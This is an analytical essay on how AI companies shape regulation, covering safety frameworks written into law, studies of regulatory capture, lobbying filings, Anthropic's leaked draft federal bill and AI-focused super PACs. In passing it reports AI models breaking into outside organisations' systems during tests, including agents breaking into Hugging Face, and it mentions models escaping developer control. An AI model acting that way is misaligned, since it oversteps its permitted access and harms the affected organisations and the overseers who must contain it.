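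Finally, a legislature may turn the company's practice into a legal standard, as California did with safety frameworks. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in 2023 and later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had hoped such policies would become voluntary industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published frameworks. When California's legislators passed SB 53 in 2025, they wrote in its findings that the major developers had already established these frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough (passage reproduced in the dataset *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). The law requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the digest published by CalMatters. Anthropic endorsed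 the bill and said it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did.

The idea then spread. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical text to SB 53, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the AI Office. Within about three years, documents that companies had invented for themselves had become part of the law in parts of the United States and in the European Union.

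A company gains when the law requires what it already does. The former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want such laws because they avoid new spending on compliance while their competitors are forced to meet the same standard. Each company also largely decides what goes into its framework. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

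New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group preferred that approach to California's, and wanted federal agencies to have the power to set minimum safety standards. New York instead ended up with a text close to California's, which mostly covers what companies must write down and report. The similarity of the texts doesn't show who brought about the change.

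SB 53 also has a more innocent explanation. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project) and no companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law also enacted parts of a report by a state expert group, which had recommended more disclosure. Advocates may have chosen to require published frameworks because they thought them useful, or because they thought a bill requiring more would fail. In the second case, the companies' practice would have limited the law without anyone at a company trying to limit it.

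Companies lose some freedom when a voluntary framework becomes compulsory. Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures that developers can't quietly abandon their commitments as models improve or competition gets tougher. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the company argues that the law stops rivals from weakening their safety commitments to gain an edge. This benefits the public and any company that intended to keep its promises anyway. However, Anthropic now has both a compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal duties, and a responsible scaling policy that remains voluntary and may go further than the law. Presumably the state can enforce only the compliance framework.

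In Europe, companies have a more direct part in writing the detailed rules. The AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards and codes of practice, and industry helps draft both, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The standards ran late, which was a key reason the Act's duties for high-risk systems were also late. A company can therefore benefit from a slow standard as well as a weak one. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected that some companies might be holding up standards bodies on purpose.

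### Technology that lowers the cost of law

The most developed theory of how safety research affects regulation is in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025). Yew and Judge call a technology anti-regulatory when companies present it as protective and it also influences how governments oversee them. The idea goes back to the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that computer code could be a "tool to minimize the costs of law". Wu was writing about file-sharing networks such as Napster and KaZaA, whose design made copyright law hard to apply.

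Wu distinguished mechanisms of avoidance from mechanisms of change. A mechanism of avoidance leaves the rule in place but reduces its burden, either by lowering the chance of detection or by achieving the same effect through conduct the rule doesn't cover. A mechanism of change alters the rule so that the conduct carries a smaller penalty or none. Wu associated change with lobbying and treated code mainly as a means of avoidance. Yew and Judge add that technical work can also be a mechanism of change.

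Their examples of avoidance all concern data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to share encrypted records so that Google could find out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop. The encryption let the companies find matches without showing each other their raw data. Google could then say that neither side saw the other's personally identifiable information, which is what many privacy laws protect. This gave shoppers some real protection, but Google still learned about their purchases.

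In federated learning, a form of decentralised training, users' devices do part of the training and send back only the resulting updates, so the company never collects the underlying data. Google told the European Union in 2021 that such techniques would make it difficult to show compliance with the dataset requirements in the draft AI Act. Synthetic data, which a computer generates, may let a company avoid questions about consent and copyright. Adobe advertises its Firefly image generator as designed not to infringe copyright, but up to 14 percent of Firefly's training data may have come from Midjourney, another image generator, which was trained on real-world images.

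The mechanisms of change relate more closely to AI safety. Yew and Judge compare them to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to contain a wildfire. Similarly, a company that already has a safety programme leaves less room for a government to impose a different one.

Yew and Judge's main example is evaluations, the tests of what a model can do. They call the promises that safety frameworks attach to capability thresholds "if-then commitments". These can reassure people only if the tests are reliable. But companies have also argued that the science behind the tests is too young to support detailed law. In a 2023 response to a request for comment, OpenAI called risk and capability evaluation "nascent" and suggested that governments work on maturing it. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, an earlier California bill, Dario Amodei wrote that nascency "is a reason not to legislate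 too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge think the claim that evaluations are rigorous and the claim that the science is young support each other. Rigorous evaluations make voluntary frameworks look sufficient. Because the science is young, binding law looks premature and the natural response is more research, which in turn makes evaluations look more rigorous. Industry pays for some of that research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers, and Meta has funded university work on evaluating language models.

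The companies are less inconsistent than this makes them sound. Amodei argued in 2024 that the science was still new, while the Anthropic policy that describes evaluations as "strong evidence" dates from 2025, and the science may have improved in between. A test can also be good enough to justify a precaution but not a fine, as when hospitals isolate patients because of quick tests that are sometimes wrong.

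But an immature science is an argument against only some kinds of law. It is a good reason not to write a fixed test score into a statute, since the test may be useless in a year. Laws that make companies disclose their results, report accidents or let outsiders run tests are harder to oppose on those grounds, because they would help the science mature. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 roughly this way, as structured transparency that builds evidence for later regulation. Amodei's wording, "too prescriptively", leaves room for such a law. Anyone who uses the argument should also say what would show that the science was ready, because otherwise it could be used indefinitely.

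Dickinson gives a different reason for waiting: hasty laws can invite regulatory capture. But waiting won't make regulators less dependent on the industry's expertise unless the government uses the time to develop its own.

Yew and Judge also doubt that frameworks change much. They quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its scaling policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". That is fair evidence that the policy changed little for Anthropic when it was new. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections under the same policy in 2025, so a framework that changes little at first can still matter later.

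Independent testing would help settle such questions, but Yew and Judge note that the UK's AI Security Institute often doesn't disclose its results, or whether companies acted on them. They compare the evaluation business to credit-rating agencies, which earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

Alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developers intend, are the other main case. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, one AI system uses written principles to identify another's harmful answers, so that people don't have to label each one. OpenAI's rule-based rewards also reduce the need for continual human input. Yew and Judge worry that officials will assume a model trained this way is compliant by design, and pay less attention to the many people whose labour still goes into it. It may also be harder to say who is liable when an automated safety process fails.

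The evidence that safety research influences the rules is thin. Yew and Judge cite documents in which the European Parliament's archive unit described Constitutional AI as ensuring that a model follows its rules. This shows an official body repeating a company's claim, but the archive unit doesn't write AI law.

Their best example of a technique that may have changed a rule is the release of open-source models. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to clarify that the AI Act would not cover open-source software, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, though not high-risk ones. Google also made an argument about privacy techniques, but the Act contains no explicit exemption for them. By itself, the open-source exemption is weak evidence that Google's request changed the Act, because other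 people had their own reasons to want open-source software exempted.

Yew and Judge accept that these techniques may protect people and that companies may describe them accurately. A technique can protect people and still help a company avoid regulation, as the encryption in the Google and Mastercard deal probably did. Their framework is therefore useful for asking what legal duty any safety measure might make seem unnecessary. It is not much use for telling a sincere company from a cynical one, because both would run the same tests and publish the same papers.

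### Three attempts to measure influence

Researchers have tried to find out how the AI industry influences policy by asking experts, reading the news and counting citations.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Their interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The interviewer showed them a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and academic capture, in which companies steer university research through money and access to computing power, came up in 10. Information management, in which companies withhold information from officials or select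 what to tell them, came up in 9.

Several experts were especially concerned about voluntary safety policies. One said that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the 2023 White House commitments essentially set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this influence isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, the kind of capture that Andrew Ferguson and David Sacks have complained about. Most did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy against the public interest, which is hard to establish when people disagree about what the public interest is.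 The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

The figure of 15 out of 17 reflects what a group of informed outsiders believed after looking at a list. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Such employees might have disagreed or known of better examples. The interviews are also getting old. Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important means of influence, and more would probably do so now, given Anthropic's donation to Public First Action. Above all, an expert can believe that companies set the agenda without identifying a rule that would have been different if they hadn't.

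In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and searched for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had put together, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common types were attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, and breaches or doubtful interpretations of existing law. The most frequent argument in companies' favour was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

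These numbers depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. This should have removed careless mistakes, but a different pair could well have settled on a different total.

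The list is also very broad. If a company ignores copyright law, Birhane and colleagues count that as a mechanism of capture, even if no regulator changed anything to suit the company. They state that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency therefore has to rest on the other research they review, not on the 249 instances. News stories are also poor evidence of safety research's influence, because reporters write about lawsuits and summits but seldom about an official who borrows a company's definition of a dangerous capability.

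US agencies generally have to invite public comments before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines what evidence these comments contain. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments, duplicates and attachments, then used a language model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664.

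In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than other groups, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were flooding regulators with technical evidence. Universities, advocacy groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, while the trade associations that often represent them cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how industry gains control over the information regulators receive.

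Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Of all citations to a commenter's own material, 55 percent came from 38 commenters, only 10 of which were businesses. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64 percent of those citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present the finding as something for others to follow up.

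The study is good evidence about businesses in general but much weaker evidence about frontier developers. Its business category covers firms of every kind, so a handful of AI companies could behave quite differently without changing the average. Counting citations also misses the most valuable thing a developer can offer, the results of its own unpublished tests, because a company that reports them may have nothing to cite. The study didn't count reports attached to a comment either. Companies can also reach officials in ways that leave no public comment to analyse, including the private meetings that Wei and colleagues heard about.

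Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals had not yet led to any. The research they cite on other subjects is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final federal rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency referred to a public comment. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court, and that they often cite well-resourced groups whose requests they reject.

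To show that a company's research changed an AI rule, someone would need drafts from before and after officials saw the research, and some reason to think that nobody else had asked for the same change. SB 53 would be a hard case even with every draft available, because Anthropic, three advocacy groups and a state expert group all favoured more disclosure.

### What only developers know

Officials who refused to listen to AI companies would write worse rules. The companies know what their unreleased models can do, how they trained them and what has gone wrong internally. The public learned from Anthropic that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Regulators in other fields also want this kind of help. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

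Wei and colleagues likewise call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. The former congressional staffer described a hearing with people from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The staffer said they gave Congress helpful information mixed with things that suited the company. A legislator without expert staff can't easily separate the two.

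Some of what companies publish supports stricter rules, including rules that would bind the companies themselves. California, for example, is using OpenAI's research on supervision against it. The break-ins Anthropic reported strengthen the case for compulsory incident reports, and perhaps for outside control over how companies run dangerous tests. Anthropic wants regulation, which is a reason for someone else to repeat its tests but not to ignore a break-in that happened.

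Governments can also depend less on what companies choose to tell them. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for academics and auditors, and reporting requirements that let officials check what industry says. The EU's AI Office already has similar powers, but few staff to use them. Some of the influence also comes too early for officials to detect with these powers. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage may be before anyone has drafted a proposal, because that stage determines what the law will look like. By then, companies have usually published their frameworks, but the public has no proposal to comment on.

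## Lobbying and election spending

A company can try to change an existing bill through lobbyists, or spend money on elections to influence who votes on it. US law requires companies to disclose some of this activity. The disclosures show how much a company spent and roughly what its lobbyists discussed, but not what they asked for. Outsiders usually learn that from letters, public statements and leaks.

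### What lobbying reports record

Companies that employ federal lobbyists file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) gives a good-faith estimate of $890,000 for total lobbying spending in the last quarter of 2025, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It names four lobbyists, who contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments. It describes the subjects only briefly, as AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy.

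Anthropic's reports are more detailed. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists twelve bills by number, on subjects such as export controls, children's safety online, military AI and jobs. The form also has a field for lobbyists' earlier government posts. Anthropic's first-quarter report (2026) lists Benjamin Merkel, formerly President Biden's liaison to the Senate. Another of its lobbyists, Jared Powell, had been chief of staff to the Republican congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, according to LegiList, a site that compiles the filings.

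Both Anthropic reports also include a catch-all entry for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could cover lobbying for a safety bill, against it, or for a weakened version. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that the subjects and expenses listed in lobbying reports don't show whether a company supports a proposal or whether its lobbying worked. Companies also don't have to divide their spending by subject, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The reports therefore don't show how much Anthropic spent on safety rules and how much on getting government contracts.

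Lobbying reports leave out a lot of companies' influence on policy. People who spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a client generally don't have to register, and congressional testimony and public comments don't count as lobbying contacts. Companies have to report spending on research only if they did it for use in lobbying, so Anthropic's totals probably exclude its red-team tests, even when the results reach a congressional committee.

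Trade groups file separate reports. The Data Center Coalition, for example, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Consultants who advise a company without lobbying for it may not report their fees. For example, TurbineOne, a defence AI company, works with a Washington lobbying firm on its AI messaging, according to Bloomberg Government. The firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees stay private.

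The federal reports also leave out lobbying in the states, where companies have fought over most of the AI safety bills that became law and over Illinois's liability bills. States have their own disclosure rules. In a California filing in January, OpenAI (2026) named a committee it sponsors, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which doesn't appear in OpenAI's federal report for the previous quarter. A complete account of OpenAI's political activity would have to combine many such records.

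### Seven quarters of spending

These are the amounts the two companies reported for federal lobbying.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| Q2 2025 | $920,000 | $620,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $1,010,000 | $920,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $840,000 | $890,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $1,560,000 | $1,020,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $1,970,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $2,110,000 | $1,530,000 |

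Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from LegiList, and OpenAI's 2025 figures come from Ithildin's *OpenAI*. The companies' filings confirm Anthropic's $1,560,000 and OpenAI's $890,000. Quartz (2026) gives the second-quarter amounts, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the third-quarter amounts. OpenAI's first-quarter figure is its first-half total minus its second-quarter amount. The first-half total was $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

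Some press reports give higher figures than the companies' own filings. Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending at $1.18 million and $1.1 million in the last two quarters of 2025, while Anthropic reported $1.01 million and $840,000. The higher figures probably add in reports from outside lobbying firms. This can count the same money twice, because a company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include its payments to outside firms in its own report. For the third quarter of 2026, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying act's.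 That difference makes Nvidia hard to compare with the others, but it doesn't obviously explain why the watchdog's total is higher.

Anthropic has spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in every quarter since early 2025 except the fourth quarter of that year. Both still spend much less than the older technology companies. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025 and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13.1 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.99 million and Google $3.57 million in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta and Google also lobby on other issues, such as privacy and online advertising, so these totals overstate the gap in AI lobbying.

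Some of Anthropic's rising spending surely went toward getting safety laws passed, but the company also had urgent business problems in Washington that would lead any company to hire more lobbyists. Early in 2026 it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Axios found that Anthropic had raised the central issues of that dispute, including "acceptable use policy" and supply-chain risk, with legislators. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had to suspend the models for nearly three weeks.

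OpenAI's lobbying focused more on safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In the third quarter it discussed cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with each other, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Antitrust protection could help developers warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it could also help them coordinate in ways that hurt customers. The report doesn't describe what limits on this protection OpenAI wanted.

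### What the companies asked for

OpenAI's position on the EU AI Act is an early example of a company favouring regulation in one place while trying to limit it in another. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. The next month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had sent European officials a paper in 2022 arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not itself a high-risk system, although some uses of it might be. The final Act did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk, but gave their developers separate duties. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025.

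Altman's two positions are compatible, since someone could want licences for future models and light rules for GPT-3. But licensing in the United States was easier to support than the European Union's rules, because Congress had no licensing bill close to passing, while the EU had a detailed draft.

In California, SB 1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off a model if it went wrong, as Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024) explains. Anthropic called the bill's core aims worthy but declined to support the first version and asked for changes. One change it obtained limited the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before a catastrophe occurred. In August 2024 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's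 benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was not certain of this, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that frontier models were a matter for federal law. Newsom vetoed the bill.

Anthropic was more supportive of SB 53, the milder disclosure law that followed. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* describes it as the first large AI company to endorse the bill, though Anthropic said it would still prefer federal rules. *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned legislators they could create the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 California environmental law that critics blame for long lawsuits over new buildings.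 The comparison is weak because people can use CEQA to delay construction, while SB 53 mostly requires large developers to provide documents and reports.

Governor Hochul pressed legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties in New York's RAISE Act, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the revised version in December 2025 and said they wanted Congress to pass a national law. Their support doesn't show whether either company had asked for the weaker terms.

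The companies differed more clearly over preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed relief from regulation in exchange for cooperation with the federal government, according to Exame. That spring Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the lobbying angered White House officials, who had come to see the company as an obstacle. Anthropic was seeking government business at the time, so its opposition is fairly good evidence that it really wanted to stop the moratorium.

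| Measure | Company | Position | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI | Asked in 2022 that general-purpose models not count as high-risk in themselves; signed the code of practice in 2025 | Risk depends on how people use a model | Separate duties for general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act | Anthropic | Signed the code of practice in 2025 | The code promotes transparency and safety | Same |
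| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Did not support the first version; cautiously favoured the amended one | Changes made the benefits likely to exceed the costs | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI | Opposed | Would slow innovation; a matter for federal law | Same |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Endorsed | Formalises what developers already do | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | Warned against it | Could cause delays and lawsuits, as CEQA did | Same |
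| RAISE Act | Both | Welcomed the weakened version | A step towards a national law | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Anthropic | Lobbied against | Only a strong federal standard should override state safety laws | Removed by the Senate |
| Federal relief from regulation, 2025 | OpenAI | Proposed it for companies that cooperate with the government | Many different state rules slow innovation | No federal statute |
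| Federal preemption, 2026 | Anthropic | Circulated a bill overriding some state laws | A national policy could be stronger and broader | Company revising its draft |

Anthropic supported safety legislation earlier and more often than OpenAI. It also tended to favour disclosure over early enforcement, which is why its proposal for a federal law attracted so much attention.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

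On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, test their models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would have examined the companies and their models regularly. The evaluators would have had to tell the department within 72 hours of finding certain kinds of imminent danger, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

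The government could then have tried to stop the model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington. In exchange, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

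Many safety advocates were furious about the bill. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it would leave people less protected against catastrophic risks than existing law does. The bill would stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model and make it very hard for a federal court to do so. The federal judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer. Critics also objected that evaluators could take payment from the companies they examined and wouldn't need a licence, which would give them a reason to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

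The draft also seemed to break a condition Anthropic had set for itself. In June the company wrote that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's policy framework. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft was weaker than that framework and in places weaker than existing state laws. He argued that by Anthropic's own standard, the bill shouldn't have overridden state law at all.

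Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, partly defended the draft. He called it "pretty reasonable" and said that other frontier developers had not done as much. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, by giving auditors better access to information and employing them continuously. But he considered it weaker overall, mainly because it gave the government little power to write new rules and less power to shut down a model in an emergency. Bullock noted that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit those powers if they feared that a president would use them against a company he disliked.

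Anthropic had reason for that fear, since the government had already shut off its best models in June. But a limit on arbitrary government power also helps a company that just wants to keep selling its models, so the draft doesn't show which motive was stronger. If abuse was the main worry, Congress could instead let officials stop a model at once and give the company a quick hearing afterwards. thezvi favours roughly that arrangement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

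Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team and signs its lobbying reports, replied on 18 October. He said the draft put ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He defended preemption as a way to get a stronger national policy than the states could achieve separately. The draft left the states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and it preserved their common law on liability. But Cimino accepted that the wording needed work. TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) quotes the company calling the preemption language "not precise enough". The revision would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

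Cimino also said that Anthropic would reconsider the risk threshold, which it had taken from California law. California uses the threshold to define the catastrophes a company must plan for, so a high number only leaves some smaller disasters out of the plan. Anthropic's draft, however, would have used the same number to determine when the government could stop a model, so officials might have been unable to stop one that risked causing $900 million in damage.

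Cimino described the draft more favourably than its critics did on some points, saying it would have let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally and required a report whenever a model broke containment and got into outside systems. The reporting rule would have covered an incident like the one at Hugging Face, even though nobody died. Cimino also said the draft did not replace the government's other national security powers. Politico described the text as banning any other department from suspending a model, which is hard to reconcile with Cimino's claim.

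David Sacks objected that the bill would lower the threshold for counting as a frontier system and could hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, said the bill didn't protect public safety well enough.

thezvi took the weakness of the draft as a bad sign, because a company usually opens a negotiation by asking for more than it expects to get. But Cimino wrote that some members of Congress wouldn't pass a bill unless it constrained either the states or Washington. He had reason to think so, because Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, had told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Anthropic may have been trying to draft something that Republicans could vote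 for before the election, but even then it could have asked for more in return.

The public can judge this draft only because someone leaked it. OpenAI and Google may have circulated nothing, or something much weaker, so it would be unfair to conclude from the leak that Anthropic asks for weaker laws than its rivals. The draft does show that a company can state a demanding condition in public and then privately propose a bill that doesn't meet it.

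### The rival super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The largest one focused on AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and campaigns for a single national framework for AI. It had raised $125 million by the end of that year. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of collecting a very large sum, supporting friendly candidates in both parties and campaigning against an opponent as a warning to others.

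The network supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). In November 2025 the nonprofit announced a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

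Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose it. The group supports more regulation and has fought attempts to override state laws. Public First Action, a nonprofit with several affiliated super PACs, doesn't have to disclose its donors, though Anthropic announced its contribution.

The money for Leading the Future came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, not from OpenAI. News reports often describe the group as OpenAI's super PAC, which is misleading, and Public First as Anthropic's. The table separates company money from personal money.

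| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Company |
| Dario Amodei | A super PAC that supports AI safeguards | $1 million | Personal |
| Anthropic employees | AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates | Up to $5,000 each a year | Personal |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | $25 million | Personal |
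| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each in 2025 | Personal |
| Meta | Election spending on AI | $65 million, of which it withdrew $25 million | Company |

The Brockmans' donations are strong evidence of their own priorities but weaker evidence of OpenAI's. However, the company isn't entirely separate from Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs department, helped found the group, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI staff objected.

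Anthropic gave Public First Action a first $20 million in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026). A spokesman for the group told CNBC that it could use this money only to educate the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. But receiving $20 million for education lets the group spend more of its other money on elections. By the autumn Anthropic had given $40 million, half of the $80 million the group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's donations were more than four times what it reported spending on federal lobbying from the start of 2025 to September 2026.

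Amodei's personal donation of $1 million was tiny by comparison (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Unlike a super PAC, AnthroPAC can give money directly to candidates. Employees fund it voluntarily (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*).

### The contest over Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first announced target in November 2025, when he was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The group argued that his RAISE Act was the kind of state law that would slow American progress and help China. It spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million to help him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost the primary in June.

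By then, according to CNBC, Leading the Future supported the weakened RAISE Act but still opposed Bores for having pushed a stronger version. A legislator would reasonably conclude that accepting a compromise offers no protection from a super PAC. That could discourage others from writing strict bills, so the group might consider the money well spent even if it had no effect on the vote in Manhattan.

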